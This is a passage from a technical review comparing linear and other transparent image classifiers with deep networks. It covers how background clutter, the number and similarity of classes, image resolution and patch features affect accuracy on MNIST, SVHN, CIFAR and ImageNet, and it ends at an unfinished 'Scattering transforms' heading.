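There are no published raw-pixel results on SVHN, but the altered digits allow a rough guess at a linear classifier's accuracy. The linear SVM got 70.7% right on digits with photograph patches as backgrounds. Those digits were still centred, all the same size and always brighter than average, none of which is reliably true of SVHN. SVHN has more training images, but going from 12,000 to 60,000 adds only about 3 points on plain MNIST. A linear classifier would therefore probably score below 70% on SVHN, which means a gap of at least 28 points, compared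 with 7 on MNIST.

Many SVHN images include parts of neighbouring digits, which are an especially difficult kind of clutter because they are made of the same strokes that count as evidence for a digit. Half of an 8 at the edge of the image has this problem, whereas a patch of brick adds noise to all ten scores.

Lighting and colour cause a separate problem for linear models. Some house numbers are light on a dark plate and others are dark on a light one. Suppose every image in a dataset also appeared as its negative, with brightness *x* replaced by 1 − *x*. For any weights, the scores of an image and its negative add up to the same total, whatever the image shows:

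*w·x* + *w*·(1 − *x*) = sum of all the weights

Take one image of each digit along with its negative, 20 images in all. To get both versions of the 4 right, the total score for "4" over an image and its negative has to be higher than the total for "9". To get both versions of the 9 right, it has to be lower. Since these totals are the same for every image, at most one of the ten digits can have both versions right. The classifier labels at most 11 of the 20 images correctly, or 55%, however much data it has and however clean the background is. (Adding a constant to each score doesn't change this.)

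Real house numbers aren't exact negatives of each other, and light and dark digits may not be equally common, so 55% isn't a limit for SVHN. Nearest neighbour would lose less accuracy because it can store light and dark examples of each digit.

Even a measured gap on SVHN wouldn't isolate the effect of clutter, because SVHN images also have colour, more pixels, printed instead of handwritten digits, and more variation in position and size than MNIST images. The altered MNIST sets are better evidence because each changes one or two known things.

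### Faces on eight backgrounds

Quaia and Krauzlis (2024), in *Object recognition in primates*, varied the background behind objects cut out of photographs to test how well the early stages of primate vision could tell faces from other things. They pasted each of 1,756 grey images of faces and 1,502 of animals, fruit, vegetables and man-made objects onto a larger canvas. A program moved every image by a random amount, shrank it by up to half and turned it by up to 90 degrees either way.

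Their main model resembles the V1 model that Pinto and colleagues tested on cars and planes. It applies 7,088 fixed striped filters, sets negative responses to zero and feeds the results to a linear classifier. The researchers trained it on half of the images, tested it on the other half, and repeated this 100 times with different splits. The table gives the median accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

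| Background | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Uniform mid-grey | 85 |
| Uniform grey, as bright as the object | 85 |
| Noise with the object's own brightness values | 85 |
| Pink noise (smooth, with large patches) | 84 |
| White noise | 79 |
| Black-and-white noise | 76 |
| Scenes, blurred and with half the contrast | 76 |
| Scenes at high contrast | 69 |

Real scenes were the worst background, as with the digits. But smoothness doesn't explain the rest of the order, since pink noise is smoother than white noise and did less harm. Contrast seems to matter more here. Black-and-white noise has the highest contrast and was worse than white noise. Blurring the scenes while halving their contrast recovered 7 points. The light and dark parts of the striped filters roughly balance, so slow changes in brightness mostly cancel out, as they do with the cancelling weights in the variance calculation.

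Without the step that sets negative responses to zero, the V1 model is a linear classifier on raw pixels. This version did much worse than the full V1 model. It also did worse than a simpler model with round filters, which trailed the full model by up to 20 points.

The same kind of linear classifier, trained on AlexNet's features, was 99% accurate on blurred scenes with objects turned by up to 45 degrees, compared with 82% for the V1 model. On high-contrast scenes with objects at any angle, AlexNet's features gave 95% and the V1 model 65%, so the gap grew from 17 points to 30.

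Quaia and Krauzlis also measured performance with d′, which for this task is twice the probit of the accuracy. The gap in d′ between the models stayed roughly constant as the task got harder, except when scores were close to chance or perfect. It is about 2.8 and 2.5 in the two conditions above. This matches the pattern for digits on cluttered backgrounds, although here rotation also fit the pattern, perhaps because the V1 model isn't linear.

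The damage from clutter also depends on how different the classes are. On blurred scenes with moderate turning and shrinking, the V1 model told faces from other objects with 82% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to about chance when it had to tell men's faces from women's. When the classes differ only slightly, the classifier has a small margin, so the same background noise is enough to overwhelm it.

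### When the background helps

In all these experiments, the researchers pasted digits and faces onto randomly chosen backgrounds, so a classifier had to ignore the background to do well. In ordinary photographs, the background can help identify the object, because ships are usually on water and planes are often in the sky. Even a linear classifier can use this, because a large area of sky covers many pixels and their small contributions to its score add up.

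The variance calculation can be used to estimate how much a weak clue could help. Suppose 400 background pixels are on average 0.1 brighter in one class than in the other, and a classifier adds them up, so the average totals differ by 40. If the pixels vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.29, the total has a standard deviation of 5.8, and the classifier gets nearly every image right. If the pixels instead vary together in blocks of 25, the total's standard deviation rises to 29 and accuracy falls to about 76%. Neighboring pixels in real skies also vary together, which makes the clue less useful, but 76% is still far better than the 50% expected from guessing.

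A plane's position hardly affects a background clue such as blue sky, which fills much the same part of the frame wherever the plane is. Such clues may account for some of the linear classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and Caltech-101.

A search found no experiment that measures how much of a raw-pixel classifier's accuracy comes from the background. One could measure this by swapping the backgrounds of test photographs between classes and comparing accuracy with that on the originals. Deep networks can also use background clues, so a helpful background raises both accuracies. It would narrow the gap in percentage points only if the linear classifier gained more, which is likely when the network already recognises most of the objects. On such datasets, the experiments with random backgrounds would overstate how much clutter widens the gap.

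## Does the number of classes widen the gap?

More classes usually widen the accuracy gap, until the transparent classifier's accuracy is so low that it can't fall much further. On printed characters, the gap between logistic regression and a convolutional network grew from 14 percentage points with 100 classes to 28 with 400. But the number of classes explains none of the 49-point growth in the gap from MNIST to CIFAR-10, since both datasets have ten classes.

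### A simple model

A classifier labels an image correctly if the right class outscores every wrong one. Suppose there are *k* classes, and each of the *k* − 1 wrong ones outscores the right one with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then

accuracy = (1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻¹

The table compares a weak classifier, with *p* = 0.01, and a strong one, with *p* = 0.0001.

| Classes | Weak (%) | Strong (%) | Gap in points | Error ratio |
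|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.0 | 99.99 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 10 | 91.4 | 99.9 | 8.6 | 96 |
| 100 | 37.0 | 99.0 | 62.0 | 64 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 36.8 | 36.8 | 1.6 |

Adding classes doesn't make either classifier worse at telling two classes apart, but the weak one must get more comparisons right to label an image correctly. The accuracy gap peaks at about 95 percentage points with about 460 classes. It then shrinks because the weak classifier is already wrong on nearly every image, while the strong one continues to lose accuracy. The ratio of the weak classifier's error rate to the strong one's falls throughout.

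### Why real accuracy falls more slowly

The independence assumption is wrong for real images because the mistakes are concentrated on the same images. A classifier will score "dog" above almost any wrong class for a sharp, typical photograph of a dog, but it may score dozens of wrong classes above "dog" for a blurred one.

Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (*How many faces can be recognized?*, 2016) worked out how accuracy depends on the number of classes without assuming that all images are equally hard. For a given image, let *U* be the probability that the right class outscores a randomly chosen wrong class. The expected accuracy with *k* classes is the average of *U*ᵏ⁻¹ over all images. The simple model is the special case where *U* is 1 − *p* for every image. If *U* varies around the same average, accuracy stays the same or rises.

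As an extreme example, suppose 98% of images never lose to a wrong class and the other 2% lose to half of the wrong classes. The average *p* is 0.01, the same as for the weak classifier. But accuracy is 98% with either ten or 1,000 classes, while the simple model gives almost zero for 1,000.

The same paper has a formula for a less extreme case, in which all the scores follow bell curves of the same width and the right class's curve sits a distance *c* above the others:

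accuracy = ∫ φ(*z* − *c*) Φ(*z*)ᵏ⁻¹ d*z*

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ(*z*) is the share of the area under it to the left of *z*. Setting *c* to 3.29 for the weak classifier and 5.26 for the strong one gives them the same two-class accuracies as before. The gap is then about 6 points with ten classes, 23 with 100 and 45 with 1,000, instead of 9, 62 and 90, so it still grows, but only about half as much.

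These results assume that the classes are a random sample from a large pool and that the classifier scores each class independently of the others. Logistic regression and deep networks break the second assumption because they learn all their classes together.

### Printed characters with up to 400 classes

The closest thing to a controlled test uses Telugu, a southern Indian script with hundreds of distinct printed characters. The images come from *Telugu OCR Framework using Deep Learning* (2015), which used fifty fonts in four styles. Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini tested several classifiers on 20 and on 400 of these characters in their 2016 paper, then added a 100-character set in *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems* (2017). Naive Bayes, one of the classifiers, learns each pixel's typical values for each class and adds up the evidence from all the pixels.

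The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The last column shows the accuracy that the simple model predicts for 400 classes from the accuracy on 100 classes.

| Classifier | 20 classes | 100 classes | 400 classes | Simple model, 400 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.2 | 84.9 | 71.1 | 52 |
| Linear SVM | 86.0 | 75.8 | 54.5 | 33 |
| Naive Bayes | 94.7 | – | 60.1 | – |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.4 | – | 59.1 | – |
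| Convolutional network | 99.5 | 99.1 | 98.6 | 96 |

The comparison between 100 and 400 classes is the cleanest, because both sets have 50 training images per class. The network's lead over logistic regression doubles, and its lead over the linear SVM grows from 23 points to 44. The error ratios also grow, from 16 to 21 for logistic regression and from 26 to 32 for the SVM. The simple model predicts the direction of the gap correctly but overestimates its size, giving 45 points for logistic regression instead of 28.

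The 20-class scores are less comparable because those classifiers had 103 training images per class. Nearest neighbour has a further problem because the number of neighbours that vote was a fixed share of the training set, so about 4 voted with 20 classes and at least 40 with 400. If a class has only 50 training images, a vote among 40 neighbours will include many from other classes, so nearest neighbour might have scored much better with fewer of them voting.

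Even the comparison between 100 and 400 classes changes the amount of training data as well as the number of classes. With 50 images of each character, the training set grows from 5,000 images to 20,000. A convolutional network can use all of them to improve its filters, because strokes and curves recur across characters. A linear classifier has a separate set of weights for each class and gains less from the extra images. Any experiment that adds classes must change either the total number of images or the number per class. Keeping the total at 5,000 here would have left only 12 or 13 images per character.

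Another limit is that the researchers drew only one set of 100 characters, because retraining the network on others would have taken too long. They also don't specify the simpler models' input, which was probably the same 48×48 black-and-white images the network received.

### From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100

CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and a tenth as many training images per class. Both changes make the task harder for deep networks and linear classifiers, so the gap needn't widen. The reference networks in the accuracy table score 93.3% on CIFAR-10 and 71.4% on CIFAR-100, a drop of 22 points. The linear classifier trails by 56 points on CIFAR-10, so the gap would grow only if it scored below about 16% on CIFAR-100.

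Newer networks lose less accuracy when the number of classes rises from 10 to 100. Cao, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Class Arena*, trained ten networks on CIFAR-100, and the best scored 85.9%, 10.6 points below the 96.5% network on CIFAR-10. This raises the linear classifier's break-even score, below which the gap is wider on CIFAR-100, to about 27%. A linear classifier that scores 37.5% with ten classes would probably score below 27% with 100, so the gap probably widens when both reference networks are modern.

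Cao and colleagues also trained networks on small subsets of CIFAR-100's classes. An 18-layer network scored 96.3% with two classes, 90.7% with four and 76.1% with all 100. If mistakes against each of the other classes were independent, 96.3% accuracy with two classes would fall to about 2% with 100. The actual score was much higher partly because the 100-class network learned from 50 times as many images as the two-class one.

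The network trained on all 100 classes scored only 75.0% when tested on images from two of them. The paper's explanation is that the network had learned features irrelevant to those two classes. A simpler explanation is that it could still predict any of the 100 labels. If so, reducing the number of possible labels matters more than reducing the number of classes in the test images.

The same researchers trained networks of 18 to 152 layers on subsets of ImageNet with 2 to 1,000 classes. Accuracy rose as the number of classes fell, and with ten or fewer classes the larger networks were no longer reliably more accurate than the smaller ones. None of these experiments included a transparent classifier, so they show only how the reference network's accuracy changes.

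The gap also can't be as large with very few classes. Random guessing gets half the images right with two classes, so a classifier at chance can trail by at most 50 points. The limit is 90 points with ten classes and 99 with 100. Chance-corrected accuracy removes this effect. Two classes can still be too hard for a simple model, as cars and planes were for the V1 model that handled 102 classes.

### Similar classes matter more than many classes

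In *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?*, Deng, Berg and colleagues (2010) tested older methods on subsets of the full ImageNet collection, with an average of 450 training images per class. The best method's accuracy fell from 34% with 200 random classes to 6.4% with 10,184. They describe this as roughly halving for every tenfold increase in classes, although the two figures imply a factor of about 2.7. Both rates are far slower than the simple model predicts.

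One proposed explanation is that most wrong classes are easy to rule out. A German shepherd is easy to tell from a dishrag, and only a few similar classes, such as husky, make it harder to label. Adding 1,000 random classes adds only a handful of similar ones.

To test the effect of similarity, Deng and colleagues compared random classes with closely related ones. Accuracy on 200 random classes was more than three times as high as on 134 kinds of fungus, although the fungus set had fewer classes. Across the sets they tested, accuracy was lower when the classes were more closely related in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings that linguists built without looking at images. All four methods they tested ranked the sets in the same order of difficulty.

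That consistency shows that similarity hurts every method, but not that it hurts transparent classifiers more. The simple model suggests why it might. Suppose the weak classifier is always ten times as likely as the strong one to lose to a given wrong class:

| Task | Weak *p* | Strong *p* | Weak accuracy (%) | Strong accuracy (%) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dog breeds | 0.1 | 0.01 | 39 | 91 | 53 |
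| 100 unrelated objects | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 91 | 99 | 8 |

The ten breeds are harder for both classifiers and produce a gap six times as wide. These probabilities are invented, but Fashion-MNIST fits the pattern, since its clothes look alike and its gap is wider than MNIST's.

For deep networks, there is more direct evidence that both the number of classes and their similarity matter. In *A Lightweight Measure of Classification Difficulty from Application Dataset Characteristics* (2024), Cao, Sharma and colleagues trained three networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 with two to nine classes. Accuracy fell as they added classes, but not steadily, and they suspected that some subsets happened to contain more similar classes than others. Results from a single subset can therefore be misleading, which is why *Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes* (2020) defines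 its accuracy curve as an average over all possible subsets of each size.

*Few-Class Arena* reports a correlation of about 0.9 between networks' accuracy on ImageNet subsets and a score for how well separated the classes are. The score compares how closely an image resembles its own class with how closely it resembles the most similar other class. But the subsets ranged from 2 to 100 classes, and an image tends to have a closer match among the other classes when there are more of them, so the correlation mixes the effect of class similarity with the effect of the number of classes.

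The number of classes can also change which simple classifier is best. Deng and colleagues gave a linear SVM and nearest neighbour the same input, a count of small standard patches in each photograph. The SVM was clearly more accurate with 200 classes, but nearest neighbour was slightly more accurate with more than 7,000. They suggest that each of the SVM's 7,000 scores is another chance for a false alarm. Neither classifier used raw pixels, so for the classifiers in the accuracy table, the ranking might switch at a different number of classes or not at all.

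### Coarse and fine labels

Merging similar classes seems an obvious way to isolate the effect of the number of classes, because the photographs stay the same. CIFAR-100 comes with 20 broad labels as well as its 100 fine ones. A search found no test of a raw-pixel classifier on both sets of labels.

Merging labels after a classifier has chosen can't lower its accuracy, since an image with the right fine label also gets the right broad one. But training a linear classifier on broad labels can lower its accuracy. A linear classifier can correctly label the dark, medium and bright single-pixel images from earlier as three classes. If dark and bright are merged into one class, "extreme", the classifier has only one threshold to separate medium from both, so it gets at most two of the three images right.

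A network with a hidden layer can solve both versions, so reducing the number of classes from three to two widens the gap here from zero to a third of the images. Broad classes of photographs cause the same difficulty, such as a horse class that includes horses facing left and horses facing right.

### A ceiling for every classifier

Some classes overlap so much that no classifier could always tell them apart. Franco, Febres and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Misclassification*, propose a way to estimate the highest accuracy that any classifier could reach on a given problem. They base it on entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and apply it to the mix of classes around each example. With the scaling they choose, the formula reduces to something simple:

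estimated limit = average, over all examples, of the most common class's share among nearby examples

If 24 of an image's 32 nearest neighbours are 4s and the other eight are 9s, that image contributes 0.75.

The ceiling applies to every classifier, including the reference network, so it limits how large the gap can be but doesn't determine its size. With a ceiling of 95%, the gap could be 1 point or 60. If adding classes that truly overlap lowered the ceiling to 70%, a linear classifier with 20% accuracy could trail the reference network by at most 50 points.

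The estimate is also least reliable with many classes, where it would be most useful here. Franco and colleagues tested it on artificial datasets with between 4 and 64 classes. It followed the accuracy of neural networks well with four and eight classes, but got worse as the number grew. Every dataset had 25,000 examples, so the number per class fell from 6,250 to about 390, and neighbours of the right class became harder to find.

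It failed on Digits, a small dataset similar to MNIST, even though Digits has only ten classes. The researchers attribute the failure to their distance measures, which can place a 1 too close to a 7, or a 3 too close to an 8. Nearest neighbour has the same weakness on raw pixels. A low estimate from the raw pixels of photographs could therefore mean only that pixel distance is a poor guide to the class. In that case, a deep network could score well above the estimated limit.

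## Does image resolution widen the gap?

Higher resolution probably widens the gap on photographs, mainly because deep networks use the extra detail and linear classifiers hardly do. On ImageNet, deep networks gain 15 to 20 percentage points in accuracy when the images grow from 16 to 64 pixels a side. On CIFAR-10, a linear classifier loses less than one point when its test images shrink from 32 pixels a side to 8. But resolution explains little of the gap's growth from MNIST to CIFAR-10, because MNIST images are 28 pixels wide and CIFAR-10 images are 32.

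A transparent classifier could also get worse as the number of pixels grows, which would widen the gap even if the network gained nothing.

### More weights than images

Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of weights in a linear classifier but doesn't change the small number in a convolutional filter. The table omits the constants and takes its count of ImageNet training images from Rohlfs (2022), *Problem-dependent attention and effort in neural networks*.

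| Dataset | Weights in a linear classifier | Training images | Weights per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7,840 | 60,000 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30,720 | 50,000 | 0.61 |
| ImageNet, 16×16 | 768,000 | 1,281,167 | 0.60 |
| ImageNet, 32×32 | 3,072,000 | 1,281,167 | 2.4 |
| ImageNet, 64×64 | 12,288,000 | 1,281,167 | 9.6 |
| ImageNet, 224×224 | 150,528,000 | 1,281,167 | 117 |

A classifier with many weights and few training images can easily overfit to chance patterns in those images. Two ImageNet classes have at most 2,600 training images between them, and a 224-pixel crop has 150,528 values, so a linear boundary could generally separate the images perfectly even if their labels were shuffled. The same is true at 32 pixels, with 3,072 values, but not at 16, with 768. Two CIFAR-10 classes have 10,000 training images, too many for a linear boundary on 3,072 values to separate under arbitrary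 labels.

Overfitting lowers accuracy only modestly on CIFAR-10. Abouelnaga and colleagues' logistic regression gained 3.5 points when they reduced the pixels to 200 weighted sums, so overfitting accounted for at least that much of the 56-point gap. Rohlfs used 300 sums and got 42.1% on the training images and 41.0% on the test images, so overfitting was not the main cause of that classifier's errors. On full-size ImageNet, overfitting could lower accuracy much more, at least without a strong penalty on large weights.

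### Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information

The weight counts exaggerate the danger because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. Suppose two neighbours each have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ. One can replace them with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, without losing anything. The variances are then

- sum: σ²(1 + ρ)
- difference: σ²(1 − ρ)

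When two pixels have a correlation of 0.95, their sum accounts for 97.5% of the variation and their difference for only 2.5%, so the two are almost a single input.

Fine patterns in photographs are much weaker than broad ones, and stripes half as wide typically have about a quarter of the power. Torralba, Fergus and Freeman used this in *80 million tiny images* to search 79 million web images, each stored as 32×32 colour pixels. They described each image with 19 weighted sums of its pixel values instead of all 3,072 values. The 16,000 images closest to a given one by these sums included more than 80% of its 50 true nearest neighbours.

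Correlation between pixels protects a linear classifier from overfitting only if training ignores the small differences between them. A classifier trained to fit its images as closely as possible can still overfit to this fine detail, because large weights can make up for the small range of the differences. Penalising large weights, stopping training early or keeping only the sums of pixels that vary most reduces this risk.

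### More pixels without more variety

In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) tested whether the number of pixels matters by itself. They used an image generator to make pictures of two dog breeds, basenjis and beagles. The generator makes each picture from 128 random numbers, which limits the underlying variety however many pixels the picture has. They resized the pictures to 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side. At each size, they trained a ResNet-18 on increasing numbers of examples and measured its error on 1,700 test pictures.

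The network needed about the same number of examples at every image size. With the pictures kept at 32 pixels, it needed more examples as the number of generator inputs allowed to vary rose from 16 to 128. This fits the study's broader finding that the number of examples needed depends on a dataset's intrinsic dimension rather than its pixel count.

ResNet-18 is a deep network, so the experiment doesn't settle the question for transparent classifiers. The simplest kind of enlargement, which replaces each pixel with a two-by-two block of identical pixels, can be analysed without an experiment. A linear classifier can give each copy a quarter of the original weight and produce the same scores. For nearest neighbour, every squared distance becomes four times as large, so the closest image stays the same. A decision tree has four equally good copies of each check to choose from. Only the training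 settings need adjusting, because the squares of four weights of *w*/4 add up to *w*²/4, which makes a penalty on squared weights four times weaker.

Real photographs gain detail as well as pixels. A linear classifier can still ignore the detail by spreading each weight evenly over a block, so its best possible accuracy can't fall. Nearest neighbour has no such choice. For two-by-two blocks,

squared distance = 4 × squared distance between block averages + squared distance between details,

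where the details are each pixel's departure from its block's average. If fur or leaves never line up between two photographs, the last term is mostly noise. It is also small in most photographs, which is why 19 sums were enough to find most of the nearest neighbours. A tree might suffer more, because it checks single pixels and can't average four of them to smooth out noise.

The detail is hard for a linear classifier to use because an object's position varies from image to image. If a dog shifts by 1/28 of the image's width, it moves one pixel in an image 28 pixels wide and eight pixels in one 224 pixels wide. In the larger image, a whisker two pixels wide is then multiplied by entirely different weights.

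### What networks gain from detail

*A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR datasets* measured how much accuracy networks gain from larger images. It shrank every ImageNet photograph to 64, 32 and 16 pixels a side, kept all 1,000 classes, and trained separate networks at each size. The best accuracies were 67.7%, 59.0% and 40.1%, respectively. Because the best 16-pixel network was much smaller than the other two, the table below groups networks with roughly similar numbers of weights and gives their accuracy on the validation images in per cent.

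| Weights in the network | 16×16 | 32×32 | 64×64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.4 million | 23.0 | 32.0 | 37.7 |
| 1.6 to 2.3 million | 33.4 | 43.1 | 50.2 |
| 6 to 10 million | 40.1 | 54.6 | 60.5 |
| about 37 million | – | 59.0 | 67.7 |

Increasing image size from 16 to 64 pixels per side raises accuracy by 15 points for the smallest networks and up to 20 for the larger ones. The extra detail may not account for all of this gain, because the networks for larger images also had more layers (20 at 16 pixels, 28 at 32 and 36 at 64). Network design matters about as much as resolution here, since the best 32-pixel network had an error rate of 41.0%, almost the same as AlexNet's original 40.7% on images with roughly 50 times as many pixels.

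Suppose a linear classifier scored 10% on ImageNet at every image size. The gap between it and the deep networks would be 30 points at 16 pixels, 49 at 32 and 58 at 64. It would reach 69 points on full-size images, where the best network Rohlfs tested had 79.3% accuracy. The gap would more than double without the linear classifier getting any worse. Any other constant score would give the same growth of 39 points.

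Networks gain some accuracy from larger images even when the enlargement adds no detail. In *Size Matters*, Richter, Byttner and colleagues (2021) trained networks on ImageNet photographs at 224 pixels, at 32 pixels, and at 32 pixels enlarged back to 224. The enlarged images were as blurred as the small ones, yet a ResNet-50 reached 72% of its full-size accuracy on them, compared with 28% on the small ones. Enlargement restored about 60% of the accuracy lost by shrinking for this network and about 40% for a ResNet-18.

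The same happened on CIFAR-10, where enlargement can't add any detail. ResNet-18 scored 84.6% at the original 32 pixels, 92.8% at 224 and 86.8% at 1,024. When the image is small, the later layers of a network designed for large images take in areas wider than the whole picture and contribute little. Enlarging CIFAR-10 images to 160 pixels made these layers contribute again, but placing the original images on a black canvas of that size didn't, so the size of the object matters rather than the size of the image. *Understanding the impact of image and input resolution* (2022) reports that enlarging microscope images of tissue from 96 to 448 pixels raised a network's accuracy from 79.6% to 86.0% when the training set was small.

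These results seem to conflict with the dog experiment, in which a ResNet-18 did about equally well at every image size. The tasks differ, and the networks may too. Richter and colleagues used the ImageNet version of ResNet-18 and warn that the ResNets designed for CIFAR behave very differently on small images. *A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR datasets* partly avoids this problem because its networks had one more stage for 64-pixel images and one fewer for 16-pixel images.

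On some images, deep networks gain little accuracy from higher resolution. *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2026) lists ResNet-18 results for nine sets of medical images, where going from 28 to 224 pixels changed accuracy by between −3.1 and +2.3 points. *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024) also found little loss from training a ResNet-18 on medical images as small as 32 pixels instead of 512. On data like these, higher resolution could widen the gap only by making the transparent classifier less accurate.

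People don't need much resolution either. Torralba and colleagues asked six people to sort 585 colour photographs into 15 kinds of scene, such as kitchen, forest and street. At 32×32 pixels they got more than 80% right, only 7% below their performance at 256×256, but they quickly got worse at lower resolutions. Six other people saw the photographs in grey and needed about 64×64 pixels to do as well. In a separate test, four people looked for cars in photographs only 32 pixels on the shorter side. They missed about 10% of the cars but clearly beat the best programs of the time, which had the full-size images. Missing information is therefore unlikely to explain why a linear classifier gets only 37.5% on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32×32.

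### A linear classifier on blurred images

Rohlfs came closest to testing a transparent classifier at several resolutions. He trained logistic regression and several networks on full-size images, then tested them on images shrunk and stretched back to full size. He gave logistic regression 100 weighted sums of the pixels on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 300 on the colour datasets, and found that more or fewer sums gave similar results. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. LeNet-5 is an early convolutional network.

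| Dataset | Model | Full size | Half the width | Quarter of the width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | logistic regression | 91.5 | 91.0 | 78.4 |
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 98.5 | 97.1 | 60.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | logistic regression | 83.8 | 80.2 | 72.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | LeNet-5 | 87.7 | 85.3 | 72.3 |
| SVHN | logistic regression | 24.7 | 24.4 | 23.1 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 97.3 | 96.2 | 83.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | logistic regression | 41.0 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
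| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 95.4 | 27.7 | 20.5 |

On CIFAR-10, logistic regression lost only 0.8 points of accuracy when the images were shrunk to 8×8 and stretched back to full size. Each pixel in the stretched image is a weighted sum of pixels in the 8×8 image, and the classifier takes a weighted sum of the stretched pixels. Apart from rounding, this is equivalent to a linear classifier on the 8×8 image, with 192 input values and 1,920 weights. A linear classifier can therefore do almost as well with a sixteenth of the pixels.

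The network's drop to 27.7% is much less informative. Rohlfs concludes that accurate classification of CIFAR-10 appears to need the full-resolution image, but his network was not trained on blurred images. The same mismatch between training and test images affects his ImageNet results. His best network trained on full-size photographs scored 5.1% on photographs shrunk to 16 pixels, while a network trained at that size gets 40.1%. A network trained on 16-pixel CIFAR-10 images would almost certainly beat the linear classifier by a wide margin.

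On SVHN, ResNet-18 still scored 83.7% on 8×8 images without retraining, 61 points above logistic regression. Its lead at full size was 73 points. Most of the SVHN gap is therefore present with only 192 values per image.

Rohlfs's 24.7% also supplies the accuracy table's missing figure for a linear classifier on SVHN. It is far below the rough upper estimate of 70% based on digits with photographs behind them. The gap to the table's reference network is 73 points, wider than the 56 on CIFAR-10, which has the same image size and number of classes. Rohlfs suggests that the varied colours and neighbouring digits are too complex for 300 sums to capture. The mixture of light and dark digits may matter more, because it limits a linear classifier no matter how many sums it receives.

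### The missing experiment

A search found no study that trained a linear model, tree or nearest-neighbour classifier separately at several resolutions of the same photographs. The public 16-, 32- and 64-pixel versions of ImageNet would suit such a test well. Even at 64 pixels, a linear classifier would have only 12.3 million weights, a third as many as the largest network in the comparison.

Researchers would train each transparent classifier and a suitable network at all three sizes, tuning the penalty on large weights each time. They would also need a fourth image set, shrunk to 16 pixels and enlarged back to 64. Comparing it with the 16-pixel set would show the effect of pixel count alone, and comparing it with the true 64-pixel set would show the effect of detail. If training accuracy rose with resolution while test accuracy fell, the cause would be overfitting, and repeating the test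 with fewer training images should make the drop larger.

Images used to compare classifiers shouldn't be too small. *Better than classical?* (2024), a study of how researchers test quantum machine learning models, notes that 70% of MNIST's test images also occur in the training set when the images are reduced to 4×4 pixels. A nearest-neighbour classifier could then label most of the test set by finding exact copies.

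## How far do stronger transparent models close the gap?

A linear classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises from 37.5% to 86.9% when it receives a simple description of small image patches instead of raw pixels. This closes nearly nine tenths of the gap to the reference network, so most of the gap comes from working on raw pixels, and a model can close most of it without many learned layers. On ImageNet, the same method reaches only 36.0%, less than half of a good network's accuracy. The models that come closest to deep networks on ImageNet learn their features from labelled images, and researchers disagree about whether they are transparent.

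### A linear classifier on patches

Louis Thiry and colleagues describe the patch method in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods*. With their settings for CIFAR-10, it works like this:

1. Draw patches at random from the training images. Each patch is 6×6 pixels in colour, or 108 values, and the largest version uses 60,000 of them. The method also stores the negative of each patch.
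2. Whiten the patches, which means rescaling them so that every independent pattern of variation counts about equally. Without this step, the distance between two patches would depend mostly on overall brightness and colour, because neighbouring pixels are so alike.
3. Take the patch at every position of a new image, whiten it, and measure its distance to each stored patch. Write 1 for the nearest 40% of stored patches and 0 for the rest.
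4. Average these 1s and 0s over small overlapping regions. The result records how often each stored patch was among the nearest in each part of the image.
5. Train a linear classifier on the averages.

Only the last step uses labels. Steps 3 and 4 handle the small shifts that make a linear classifier on raw pixels fail, because an edge that moves by a pixel or two still resembles the same stored patches and mostly stays in the same region.

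The method scored 85.6% with 10,000 patches and 86.7% with 60,000. Replacing the 1s and 0s with a smooth score raised the 60,000-patch result to 86.9%. Thiry and colleagues also tried a small network with one hidden layer in place of the linear classifier, which raised accuracy to 88.5%, close to the 89.1% they list for AlexNet. Unlike the raw-pixel classifier, their models were also trained on shifted and mirrored copies of the images, but this added only about 2 points in a smaller version of the method.

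The patches have to look like pieces of photographs, but it hardly matters which photographs. Replacing the patches with random noise lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, while taking them from ImageNet lowered it by only 0.4. Using labels to adjust the patches did not improve accuracy, at least with 2,048 patches.

For ImageNet, the researchers shrank the photographs to 64 pixels a side and used 2,048 patches. The table includes top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the right label is among the model's five highest-scoring labels.

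| Patch method on ImageNet | Top-1 (%) | Top-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 pixels, linear classifier | 33.2 | 54.3 |
| 128 pixels, linear classifier | 36.0 | 57.6 |
| 64 pixels, one hidden layer | 39.4 | 62.1 |

The best network trained on 64-pixel ImageNet photographs scores 67.7%, so the gap at equal resolution is 34.5 points. On CIFAR-10 the gap is 6 to 10 points, depending on the reference network. The smaller number of patches used on ImageNet probably explains only part of this difference, because on CIFAR-10, using 2,048 patches instead of 60,000 lowered accuracy by about 4 points, to 82.5%. A task with 1,000 classes may need more patches, though.

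Small patches contain more information than this method extracts. Thiry and colleagues cite BagNet, a 50-layer network that also uses only small patches (9×9 pixels) and reaches 70.0% top-5 accuracy. BagNet was given higher-resolution photographs, so the comparison is rough, but a good part of the remaining gap seems to come from how a model processes each patch rather than from processing larger areas at once.

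### Scattering transforms

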